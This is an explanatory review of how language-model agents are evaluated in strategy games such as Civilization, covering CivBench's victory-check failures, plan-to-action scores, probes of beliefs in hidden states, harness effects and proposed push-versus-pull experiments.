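The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. The top three models started playing these opponents early in the hour, while their own programs were still losing. Some of the weakest models rarely or never played them. Choosing a practice opponent is a kind of query, since a model can test its program against a strong opponent only by arranging a game.

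Harder practice may not have caused the better results. There are only nine models, and a more capable model may both choose harder opponents and write better code. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker programs and still tied for third. A researcher could test the effect by assigning practice opponents at random.

Scores also varied between attempts by the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Over 234 games, luck alone could put about 7 points between the best and worst of five equally good programs. The GPT and Claude gaps may therefore be mostly noise, but Gemini's programs probably did differ in quality. A single attempt could have placed Gemini well above or below its average.

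### Ranking agents across many games

A model's success in one game may not carry over to others. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 147,015 matches played by 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game. The matches cost about $1.4 million.

To save money, they stopped testing pairs of models once the better one was clear. Their software calculates its confidence *q* that it has the order right. Up to 95%, it keeps the full planned number of matches. Above that, it keeps a fraction

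1 − (20(*q* − 0.95))³

which is 78% at a confidence of 98% and 49% at 99%. This reduced the number of matches by 62% compared with testing every pair equally. Most of the savings came from unequal pairs. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other still used 96% of their planned matches, so the method would help less with models as hard to separate as those in CivBench.

The ranking gives each game equal weight, however many matches it has. It includes three of CivBench's models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 228 points, GPT-5.4 at 208 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 147. At these ratings, GPT-5.4 should score about 59% against Claude across the ranked games. In Civilization VI, Claude won two games and GPT-5.4 won none. Claude may be better at Civilization, but the difference in wins is too small to tell.

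Models with similar overall ratings can also have different strengths. In the first release of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Claude did better at most of the board games, while Sol beat it 118 to 82 at poker. By the latest release, which included more models and matches, the gap between their overall ratings had grown to 26 points.

To describe such differences, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate how much each game depends on six skills, such as planning, spatial reasoning and reasoning under uncertainty. A model's profile scores it on each skill, giving more weight to its results in games that depend heavily on that skill. The profile still summarizes wins and losses, so a model that wins at poker gets credit for reasoning under uncertainty even if it won because its opponents made obvious mistakes.

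Averages within a group of similar games can also mislead. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) found that rankings mostly carried over between ten modern board games. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 51% on the arena's performance measure in spatial games and 49% in the others. This suggests no particular strength or weakness in spatial games, but its results varied substantially among them.

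Of Plomecka and colleagues' ten games, Dark Hex is the closest to a query-only setting. Two players each try to connect two sides of a board without seeing the other's stones, and a player discovers an enemy stone only by trying to place their own on the same cell. Each attempt is therefore partly a query. The ranking uses only who won, but a record of the attempts could also show whether a player searched in sensible places.

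## When an agent loses, did it fail to look, to understand or to act?

In 12 of CivBench's 20 defeats, the agent checked victory progress during the last 20 turns, so a failure to look cannot explain every loss. An agent responds to a fact only if some query returns that fact, the agent makes the query, the answer changes its belief, and the agent acts on the new belief.

Failing any of these four conditions can lead to the same bad move. Suppose each condition holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do. The agent then responds to 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the facts that matter. Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 0.8³ ≈ 51%, because some facts would still be out of reach and the agent would still misread or ignore others.

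| Condition | How to test it | What can mislead the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Make the query in a saved copy of the position | The tool may have failed during the game even if it works now |
| Retrieved | Search all the text the agent received | The answer may have dropped out of the agent's context before the decision |
| Believed | Question a copy of the agent, or estimate its belief from the model's internal state | The question may prompt the copy to consider something the agent had not |
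| Acted on | Compare the agent's orders with the best response to its belief | The evaluator may be wrong about the best response |

The test for retrieval has to cover more than calls to the obvious tool. The end-of-turn report, for example, mentions threats near the agent's cities. In the sample turn that Andrews and colleagues print, `get_game_overview` also ranks the civilisations by score, so an agent that wanted only to see its treasury would learn who led on points. (The overview in Wilkinson's Polish game had no such ranking.)

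### Three games that went wrong in different ways

Three games in Wilkinson's essay *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* show that the sensorium effect does not explain every missed threat.

The agent playing Korea formed a belief about how its game was going and never compared it with the standings. This case is the closest of the three to the sensorium effect, but confirming that would require checking the trace. If the agent never called up the standings, it failed to look. If a ranking had already appeared in an overview, it had the numbers and failed to revise its belief. More frequent checks would help in the first case but might change nothing in the second.

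The agent playing India saw the religious threat from France and set it aside, so the failure came after retrieval. Whether it lay in the agent's belief or its action depends on how likely the agent thought a French victory was. In the earlier example of a rival's bid, switching plans was worthwhile only if the chance of a bid was above one third. If the same payoffs applied here, an agent that gave a French victory a 10% chance and carried on would be reasoning well from a poor estimate, while one that gave it a 70% chance and carried on would be ignoring its own estimate.

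In the Portugal game, the tool that reports victory progress was broken, so blaming the agent for not knowing this information would be blaming it for a fault in the harness. An error message shows the agent that it lacks the answer, but a plausible wrong answer can leave it confident in a false belief. Counting queries misses this difference because a call to a broken tool counts as a check either way.

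Several conditions can also fail in one game. In the game that gives the essay its title, Wilkinson describes an agent that noticed France's cultural influence only after it had spread for about a hundred turns. Every countermeasure the agent then tried was broken, and on turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

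These games may not be among the 23 runs in the CivBench paper. Andrews and colleagues do not match the essay's games to their runs, and they also describe 19 development runs from before the current harness, only four of which reached a natural conclusion. The Portugal game is especially hard to match to the 23 runs because `get_victory_progress` was broken throughout it, whereas in all 20 reported defeats a call to that tool would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. The three games are therefore more useful as examples of different failures than as evidence of how common each one is.

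### Reading beliefs from inside a model

An agent's diary contains only what the agent chose to write down. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also estimated beliefs from the internal workings of three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The prompt always contained the player's full observable game history, so the models did not have to look anything up, and any failure came after retrieval.

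The models played three kinds of game. In the first, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and their payoffs depend on both choices. The model has to work out how its opponent tends to play. The second is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, in which three players each hold one hidden card from a deck of 20. The third is *The Chameleon*, a party game in which every player except one knows a secret word. The players give one-word clues and then vote on who doesn't know the secret word.

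Before a language model produces a word, it converts its prompt into long lists of numbers, which researchers call hidden states. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates a fact from these numbers:

estimate = W*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, and the researchers choose W and *b* to give the best estimates on games where they know the answer. They then test the formula on other games. Sobotka and colleagues took the hidden state from just before the model chose its move. For comparison, they gave the model the same history and asked it about the same fact in ordinary words.

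The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and hidden card. The exception was the secret word in *The Chameleon*, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. An evaluator who relies on an agent's answers may therefore underestimate what the model has inferred.

A probe could in principle do some of the inference itself. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of formula directly on the facts stated in the prompt. This formula did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the models must have done most of that inference. But it estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, a task that is nearly the same as counting the opponent's past moves.

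### Beliefs that respond less over time

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how the models' beliefs changed after each new observation. In one of their games, the opponent is one of two types. The first type plays action A 28% of the time, and the second plays it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by

0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25

An agent that starts at 50% should move to 69% after one A and to 84% after two. The researchers correlated the changes in the models' beliefs, measured in log odds, with the changes that Bayes' rule requires.

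The beliefs decoded from hidden states followed Bayes' rule fairly well at first, then drifted from it. The correlation between changes in these beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule requires fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated games and by turn 3 in the other two games. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The prompts were short, so the models had not run out of context.

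These figures may overstate the effect on decisions. Moving from 98% to 99% doubles the odds, just as moving from 50% to 67% does. A nearly certain model can therefore do badly on this measure while its best action stays the same. In Civilization VI, weak updating would matter most when a rival changes its plans late in the game, because the agent would then need to overturn a long-held belief.

The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's hidden states, and moves from the middle of the game were the hardest. If agents with tools show the same pattern, a victory check in the middle of a long context could influence the agent's decisions less than an evaluator would expect from the trace.

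### Do models act on what they believe?

In 1,000 repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given each model's decoded belief about its opponent. Taking that action would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games.

That percentage is a poor measure of how much the models lost. The researchers compared a single action with the model's own probabilities across actions, so if the decoded belief points to the better action, switching to it counts as an improvement even when the model already chose that action 99% of the time. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on its decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of what it missed. The overall conclusion was the same when the researchers used each model's most likely action, and when they used its stated beliefs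 instead of the decoded ones.

The result is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it first appears, because the researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, while action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model doesn't need an accurate belief about its opponent to choose B, so a model that sometimes picks A has failed to compare payoffs.

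The models played poorly partly because they were biased towards the letter A. When A was the better action, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less reliable when B was better. Reversing the order of the options didn't remove the bias, so it came from the letter itself rather than its position.

The researchers then pushed the hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they would make if that belief were true. It did so in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss 20B in the poker game, the effect was no better than chance. The models may convert their beliefs into actions badly, or they may choose actions using other information that the probe only partly captures.

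Models can also act well when an evaluator struggles to decode the expected belief. In one version of the repeated game, the prompt gave only the payoffs of two possible opponent types, and the model had to infer the type from those payoffs and the opponent's moves. Llama's belief about the type was hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions.

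The three main models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 mini. Its gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. An agent playing Civilization VI chooses among far more than three options.

### Why supplying beliefs helps in some studies

To help models use their own beliefs better, Sobotka and colleagues put the decoded beliefs in the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal and weakened their preference for the letter A, but it did not consistently improve their payoffs.

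Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, had more success with agents connected to a separate program that tracked where hidden objects might be. An agent could query the program for an object's location and get a list of possible places, usually ranked by probability. They tested this in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks; in ScienceWorld, where agents do school science experiments in a ten-room house; and in BabyAI, where agents move around a grid and see only part of it.

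If an object could be in any of ten places, the program starts by giving each a probability of 10%. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the program sets that probability to zero and rescales the others. After four unsuccessful searches, each of the six remaining places has a probability of 17%.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two prompting methods. Giving the agents both access to beliefs and a tool that rejected invalid moves improved every agent's performance or efficiency. Sonnet gained little in the two games it already played well, but beliefs helped it substantially in BabyAI. It rarely made invalid moves in that game, and the tool that rejected them added little.

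The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they supplied different things. Sobotka and colleagues gave a model an estimate taken from its own hidden state, based on evidence already in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues gave agents accurate beliefs from a hand-written program that used the game's rules about where objects can appear. Those rules were new information to the agents. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the beliefs, it used up its moves searching shelves, cabinets and other places, some of which could never contain an egg in that game. With them, it searched only places that could, and eventually found the egg.

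The beliefs were also easier to act on. An agent that learns where an egg might be can go there and look, while a player in a repeated game has to combine the opponent's likely moves with four payoffs before it can choose.

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate the value of beliefs from the value of memory. They tested a version of the program that remembered everything the agent had seen but, for any object the agent had not found, replied only that it had not yet been observed. Llama and Qwen did consistently better with the full beliefs in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. However, the memory version also lacked the list of places where an object could be, so the comparison shows the combined value of that list and of tracking what remains possible.

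Another experiment tested how much it helps to know the probabilities. The researchers changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others. Agents that saw only the possible places eventually did about as well as agents that also saw the probabilities, but they took longer. Searching the most likely places first saves time. The researchers made the probability of the *k*-th most likely place proportional to 1/*k*^1.25, so with ten places, the most likely has a probability of 42%. An agent that searches in order of probability needs 2.9 searches on average, compared with 5.5 for one that searches in random order. Both find the object if they have time to search everywhere.

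These results suggest that a statement such as "Babylon has a 40% chance of winning within 50 turns" would help a Civilization agent most if it contained something the agent had not worked out and pointed to a clear response. But Kumar and colleagues' program provides beliefs only on request, so an agent that never thinks to check on Babylon would not think to ask for the probability either.

### Pausing the game to ask what the agent knows

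The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Mica Endsley introduced it in 1988 to find out what a pilot or controller knows during a task. While the operator works in a simulator, the researcher freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

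The questions cover three levels of awareness: what the operator has perceived, what they understand it to mean, and what they expect to happen next. For Civilization VI, an evaluator could ask how many space projects Babylon has completed, whether Babylon is ahead of the agent in the race for a science victory, and who is likely to win if nothing changes. An agent that answers only the first question correctly has retrieved the fact but not understood its importance.

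A language model is in some ways easier to question than a pilot. Civilization VI waits while the agent thinks, and the evaluator can question a copy of the agent, so the original continues its game without seeing the questions. Sobotka and colleagues came close to this procedure when they had each model answer questions from the history of a game in progress.

Blanking the display is harder because an evaluator can take away the copy's tools, but the answers to its earlier queries remain in its context. This makes the test closer to an open-book exam. The question can also change what the copy thinks about. Suppose the agent checked victory progress on turn 160 and then gave all its attention to a war. If the evaluator asks the copy on turn 175 whether any rival is close to winning, it may search its context, find the old report and answer correctly, while the original agent may still be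 ignoring that report. A correct answer therefore shows that the agent could have identified the threat from the information it had, but not that the threat influenced its decision.

Wrong answers also need careful interpretation, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models' answers were often less accurate than what could be read from their hidden states. An evaluator should at least let the agent give probabilities and state when it last checked. If an agent last saw Babylon's progress 75 turns ago, "no threat" and "no threat when I last looked" reflect very different beliefs. With the earlier example's 1% chance of a new bid per turn, the agent should put the chance of a new bid since then at 53%.

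The evaluator should also choose pause points without regard to how the game ended. Pausing only shortly before defeats will reveal many agents that overlooked a threat, but it will not show how often agents see threats that don't exist.

### From plans to orders

CivBench measures the last step, from intention to action, with RAG@K. Andrews and colleagues extracted concrete commitments from the plans in the agents' diaries, such as founding a city or researching a technology, and checked whether the agent carried them out within *K* turns:

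RAG@*K* = (*Y* + 0.5*P*) / *N*

*Y* is the number of commitments the agent carried out, *P* is the number it partly carried out, and *N* is the total. A higher "reflection–action gap" score means, despite the name, that the agent did more of what it planned.

| Turns allowed | All commitments | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.8% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 33.6% |
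| 10 | 57.7% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 63.4% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 57.3% |

The overall score rises by 17 points between 5 and 10 turns, but by only 6 points over the following 10. Part of the first rise reflects the playbook's instruction to plan up to ten turns ahead, since an agent that schedules a city for turn 8 should not have founded it by turn 5. Delay less easily explains the commitments still unfinished after 20 turns, when the agents had carried out 18.3% only partly and another 27.5% not at all.

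The figures come from a small sample of 142 commitments, taken from 27 diary entries in 13 runs. The researchers chose entries from the early, middle and late parts of games, but not at random. They had planned to use 35 entries from 14 runs, but one entry contained no plan, and the labelling program's output was unreadable for seven others, six of which came from GPT-5.4. If those six entries contained unusually complicated plans, GPT-5.4's score could be too high.

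The sample is also uneven. The published percentages are consistent with 68 commitments from GPT-5.4, 55 from Claude and only 19 from Gemini, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to less than one commitment. The three models' confidence intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every commitment as independent even though each diary entry supplied about five and one surprise attack could disrupt them all. If the outcomes within an entry had a correlation of 0.3, the 142 commitments would provide only as much information as about 62 independent ones.

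Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, extracted and labelled the commitments. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with it on 92%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so the 10-turn labels are fairly reliable. The labels for 5 and 20 turns received less scrutiny, since the researchers derived them from the 10-turn labels with some automated steps and three manual corrections. Haiku might have been biased towards Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to the same model family, but Opus got the lowest score of the three.

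### Neglect or a change of plan?

The main weakness of RAG@K, as Andrews and colleagues acknowledge, is that it cannot distinguish an agent that forgets its plan from one that has a good reason to drop it. For example, an agent might plan to found a city in five turns, only for barbarians to appear on the route. It gets no credit if it keeps its settler at home, but may get half credit if it sends the settler to its death. An agent that never adapts could therefore get a perfect score.

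Three of the unfulfilled commitments the researchers quote show that explanations can vary. One agent did not build campuses in its new cities, and another did not found its second city. Either could have met an obstacle or found a better use for its production. The third agent did not check victory progress. Checking takes a single call and does not depend on gold, units or land, so a sensible change of plan is less likely. This agent had decided to look and then did not, so a failure to look can also be a failure to act.

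The diary could help separate the two explanations. If the agent's next entries mention the barbarians and give a new date for the city, the agent has replanned. If the city disappears from the diary without comment, neglect is more likely, though the agent may have changed its plan without recording it. An evaluator could get clearer evidence by requiring the agent to mark each earlier commitment as done, delayed or cancelled, with a reason. Andrews and colleagues suggest tracking commitments this way, but to help the agent rather than to evaluate it. The requirement would probably change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because the agent would see its old plans every time it filled in the list.

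The playbook also prompts the agent to make plans it might not otherwise have made. An agent that lists ten ambitious projects and completes six gets a lower RAG@K score than one that lists two easy projects and completes both. RAG@K is therefore useful for judging how reliably the plans in an agent's diary predict its next moves, but less useful for judging how well the agent acts.

### Replaying one position

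The most direct way to find where a decision went wrong is to return to it and change one thing. An evaluator would save the game before a defeat, restore the agent's context from the trace, and let the agent play the next ten turns many times. The replays would differ only in what the evaluator adds to the context at the start:

| Version | Added to the context |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing |
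| Control | The answer to an irrelevant query of similar length |
| Fact | The true answer from `get_victory_progress` |
| Conclusion | The same answer, plus a sentence stating that Babylon will win in 30 turns unless someone stops it |

The control is necessary because any new report might make the agent reconsider its plans. Suppose the agent takes steps against Babylon in 15% of replays with the control, 40% with the fact and 70% with the conclusion. The missing fact then accounts for 25 percentage points, and the agent's failure to see what the fact meant accounts for another 30. In the other 30% of replays with the conclusion, the agent takes no steps against Babylon even though the evaluator has spelled out the danger. It may be failing to act, or it may have judged that it cannot stop Babylon.

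Detecting a difference between 15% and 40% would take 49 replays of each version, or 196 in all, by the formula used earlier for win rates. Each ten-turn replay would cost roughly $1 to $8 at CivBench's average prices, so the whole test would cost about $200 to $1,500, much less than 100 full games. Restoring a long context could add to the cost. The evaluator would also need a saved game from the right turn, because a log of tool calls is not enough to restart Civilization VI.

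Besides counting responses, the evaluator should play some replays to the end to see whether the response helped, since Sobotka and colleagues found that supplied beliefs changed what models did without reliably improving their payoffs. The test should also include positions where the report shows no serious threat, because an agent that diverts its cities after every report is reacting to the insertion of a report rather than to its contents.

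The design would give different results for Wilkinson's three games if his descriptions are right. Adding the standings should change the Korean agent's play if it had never retrieved them. The Indian agent had already seen the religious threat, so repeating the report should make little difference, and only stating the conclusion plainly might change its play. For Portugal, adding the answer the broken tool should have returned would show what the agent would have done with a working tool.

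## How much of the behaviour comes from the interface and the instructions?

A broken victory tool is a fault in the harness, but a harness that works also affects what an agent asks, because its developers choose the tool names, the wording of the answers and the advice the agent reads before it starts. CivBench found a low rate of victory checks across four model families, but they all played through one harness, and the same models might check more or less often through another.

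In the Civilization V study, Chen and colleagues rate "strategists", each defined as a model in a particular set-up, so the interface and instructions are part of the player being rated. They compare their ratings to marks in a written exam, which depend partly on how comfortable the candidate is with a pen.

### What could steer attention in CivBench

The text that CivBench's tools return emphasises some dangers more than others. Andrews and colleagues mark threatening units in bold, put "!!" beside unimproved resources, and highlight cities that are starving or losing loyalty. They describe this selectiveness as intentional. Most of these warnings concern the agent's own units and cities, which it looks up constantly to give them orders. The agent sees a warning about a rival's progress towards victory only when it calls the tool that returns it.

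The tool's name may matter too. `get_victory_progress` sounds like a way to check how close the agent is to winning, so an agent far from winning might see little reason to call it. The agent might call the tool more often if it had a name such as `get_rival_threats`. This would be easy to test, since the tool could return exactly the same text under either name.

The overview may also lead an agent to assume that it has already checked on its rivals. In the sample turn that Andrews and colleagues print, the overview lists Babylon's score as 245 and the agent's as 198. The playbook calls for more than a score comparison in the diary's *strategic* field, including the viability of each path to victory. But the sample entry reads "Babylon leads by 47 score", which follows from the overview alone, and contains nothing about victory progress. An agent could fill in the field this way every turn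 without ever calling `get_victory_progress`. Still, an agent with no diary might think about its rivals even less.

The playbook warns agents that they know only what they query, and it includes 20-turn checks. Both probably increase monitoring. If so, models given only the tools would check even less often.

The agents followed some of the playbook's other advice much more closely, such as its target of four or five cities by turn 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each averaged 4.67 cities, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.00, and Kimi-K2.5 had three in its only game. One possible reason is that the overview shows the number of cities, so an agent can easily see that it is behind, whereas nothing in the sample output shows how many turns have passed since its last victory check. The models may also have learned from the many online guides to the game that early expansion helps, and might have expanded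 just as fast without the advice.

Andrews and colleagues softened the playbook's rules to allow "more organic behaviour", and they interpret the missed checks as departures from instructions rather than a lack of ability. The agents clearly could call the tool. But an agent that treats "every 20 turns" as advice and checks every 30 is arguably using the discretion its developers gave it, though this is harder to argue for an agent that checks every 75.

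All 23 reported runs used the same tools, text layer, playbook and diary, so the data cannot show how much each contributed to the behaviour. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run controlled tests of the text layer, the playbook or the diary.

The earlier development runs are not a fair baseline for the reported runs. Only 4 of the 19 development runs (21%) reached a natural end, while every reported run finished because only finished runs were included. A fair comparison would count every run started with the new harness, including those that crashed or stopped early. The development runs also used the most basic software that could run the game, so better software could explain an improvement even if the playbook had no effect.

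### Full reports and briefings in Civilization V

Chen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, testing each model in two set-ups. In *Simple*, the model receives a full report every turn on its cities, armies, rivals, recent events and progress towards each victory. In *Briefed*, a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, first summarises the information on cities, armies and events. The playing model can instruct the summarising model on what to focus on in the next turn's report, so it has some control over what it learns.

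The ratings come from the turn-by-turn estimates of winning chances, with the built-in AI at 1500.

| Model | Simple | Briefed | Change | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 | 167 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 | 28 |

Changing the set-up reverses the order of the models. On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet would finish ahead of Kimi about 59% of the time if both received full reports, but Kimi would finish ahead about 65% of the time if both received briefings.

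Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the set-up depends on the model:

interaction = (Briefed − Simple for Kimi) − (Briefed − Simple for Sonnet) = 67 − (−99) = 166 points

If briefings helped or harmed every model equally, the interaction would be zero, and a ranking from one set-up would also hold in the other.

The comparison is stronger because both versions of a model played in the same games, against the same opponents. Sonnet's result is the least certain because it comes from only 28 games, and some other ratings took 50 to 60 games to settle. Its rating with full reports settled within 20 games, so mainly its lower rating is in doubt. The two versions of Sonnet also tended to pursue the same science victory, so one version's success could have lowered the other's rating and widened the gap.

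Chen and colleagues did not hold the facts constant. A summary leaves things out and may contain mistakes, and the Briefed set-up also removes some details about spies and other players' opinions. It adds a tool for directing the briefers, and the playing model reads roughly half as much text. Any of these changes could explain why Kimi and Qwen improved and Sonnet got worse. Willingness to direct the briefers doesn't by itself explain the difference between the models, because Sonnet used that tool often and still did worse.

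The comparison also does not test whether models remember to check on their rivals, since both set-ups deliver victory progress every turn.

The set-up changed what some models tried to do as well as how well they played. DeepSeek-V3.2 pursued a diplomatic victory 27% of the time when it received full reports and 47% of the time when it received briefings. But models tended to keep similar patterns of switching between kinds of victory in both set-ups. Chen and colleagues counted these switches and found an average correlation of 0.76 between the two set-ups of the same model, compared with 0.07 between different models.

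### One model in six harnesses

Results can vary considerably even when the model stays the same. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of organising an agent in CivRealm, a research environment built on FreeCiv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. All six used the language model Doubao-Seed-1.8, and their average scores after 150 turns ranged from 35.4 to 60.7.

SAGA, the researchers' own system, got the highest score. Each turn, its planner receives a short digest with totals for the empire, progress towards current goals and any military alerts. It has three tools for looking up details of its cities, army or technology, which it uses only when a decision needs them. Separate controllers carry out its plans for individual cities and units.

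Jin and colleagues also tested SAGA and its two strongest competitors, CoS and HIMA, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. CoS condenses the game's history into running summaries, and HIMA combines proposals from three advisers.

| Harness | Average score with Doubao-Seed-1.8 (10 games) | Average score with GPT-4o-mini (5 games) |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 60.7 | 51.2 |
| CoS | 47.8 | 28.8 |
| HIMA | 43.7 | 27.4 |

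In this small sample, changing the harness made about as much difference as changing the model. GPT-4o-mini in SAGA scored slightly higher than Doubao in CoS, but scores varied too much between games for the difference to be meaningful. With Doubao, SAGA's lead over CoS and HIMA could also be chance (p = 0.06 and 0.10). SAGA's clearest advantage was in construction, where it averaged 16.3 buildings and the others averaged at most 7.5.

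Removing the three tools cut SAGA's average score from 60.7 to 30.9, a drop too large to be noise. But the amount of text the system read also fell, from 258,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 133,000, so the planner may have played worse because it lacked facts it needed. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent plays better when it asks for information than when it is given the same information. Testing that would require giving the planner the same facts without the tools.

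SAGA is also not a query-only agent, because it receives a digest and alerts without asking for them. Its tools cover only its own empire. The alerts report events such as an enemy unit appearing within four tiles of a city, so they would not reveal a rival building a spaceship. SAGA's prompts also contain strategic advice from its designers, which may explain some of its lead.

### AlphaStar's camera

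Researchers faced a similar question after DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program received a list of every unit on the map that was not hidden by fog. Its human opponents had to move a camera to see the same details, one area at a time.

This version beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera itself. MaNa beat a prototype of that version in a single exhibition match.

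The camera version's one loss to MaNa is very weak evidence that AlphaStar had won earlier because it could see everything at once. A program that wins 80% of its games still loses one in five. The camera version had also trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. DeepMind concluded instead that better decisions explained the original victories, because the camera version was almost as strong on its internal ranking. But that ranking measured play against other programs, which might not exploit a poorly placed camera as well as a professional would.

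Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, testing versions that had learned only by imitating human games. Against the game's "elite" built-in opponent, the version with a camera won 87% of games and the version without one won 96%, so the camera roughly tripled the share of games not won. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for the fully trained program.

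The final AlphaStar saw the game through a camera view and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It also chose when to observe the game next, typically after about a third of a second. It first learned by imitating people, then trained on a great many games in which looking at the wrong place could contribute to a defeat. A program can therefore learn to manage limited attention very well when training rewards it for winning through the same interface. This does not show how well a language model will manage its attention when given unfamiliar tools and a page of advice.

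### Remedies that change the test

Andrews and colleagues suggest testing whether agents notice threats better with scheduled queries, or with interfaces that deliver critical information without the agent asking for it. Either change could improve play, but it would also change what CivBench measures.

With scheduled checks, the harness would call `get_victory_progress` every 20 turns and give the agent the result. Every 20-turn window before a defeat would contain a check, so the number of missed warnings would fall to zero by design. An evaluator could still measure how the agent responds to the reports, but could no longer tell whether it would have looked for them itself.

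An alert appears only when a rule detects danger, such as a rival with one space project left to complete. This uses less of the agent's context, but the agent depends on whoever wrote the rule. If the rule covers spaceships and omits religion, an agent that trusts it may check religion less. The absence of an alert is evidence only about the threats the rule covers, so the agent needs to know what those are.

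A third option is to let the agent's software subscribe to notices of changes. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to CivBench's tools, supports this in its current version, released in July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client (the software that connects the model to a server) sends a `subscriptions/listen` request listing the types of change it should be notified about. The server confirms which of these it will report and must not send notices of any other type. When a chosen *resource* (a piece of data with its own address) changes, the server sends a notice containing the address but not the new contents, which the client must then request.

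A subscription therefore combines push and pull. Notices of changes arrive automatically, but someone must first subscribe and then fetch the details afterwards. The notices go to the client, so the model sees them only if the harness passes them on.

CivBench provides victory progress through a tool, so its developers would first have to offer it as a resource. Some civilisation's progress probably changes on most turns, so notices of every change would soon stop being useful. A resource that changed only when a rival came within, say, 30 turns of winning would be more useful, but it would need the same kind of rule as an alert.

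Notices can also be lost when a connection drops. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) software in Python warns that the server does not store notices for disconnected clients. A client that reconnects must subscribe again and fetch the current data, or it may treat a lost notice as a lack of news. More direct forms of push are still in development. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) lists server-initiated events among the priorities for future work.

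| Remedy | Who decides what the agent hears about | What an evaluator can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled check | The developer | Response to each report; extra checks between reports |
| Alert | The author of the rule | Response to alerts; checks on threats the rule omits |
| Subscription chosen by the model | The model, in advance | Which subscriptions it chooses; whether it reads the updates |
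| Subscription chosen by the developer | The developer | Whether the model asks for details; response to them |

Someone who wants an agent to run a business should use whichever remedy works best. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model looks for problems unprompted also needs results without the remedy. A model that does well only with alerts may be safe in a system with good alerts but unsafe in one where nobody anticipated the danger.

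### An experiment with push and pull

To test whether querying itself matters, an experiment has to give agents the same facts at the same times and change only how the facts arrive. CivBench could do this with five versions of its harness. Every version would start from the same saved games, keep the same playbook, and leave the victory tool available throughout.

| Version | What happens every 20 turns |
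|---|---|
| Free choice | Nothing |
| Reminder | The agent reads how many turns have passed since its last victory check |
| Required call | The agent must call `get_victory_progress` before giving any orders |
| Push | The harness supplies the full text that this call would return |
| Filler | The harness supplies an equally long report on something irrelevant |

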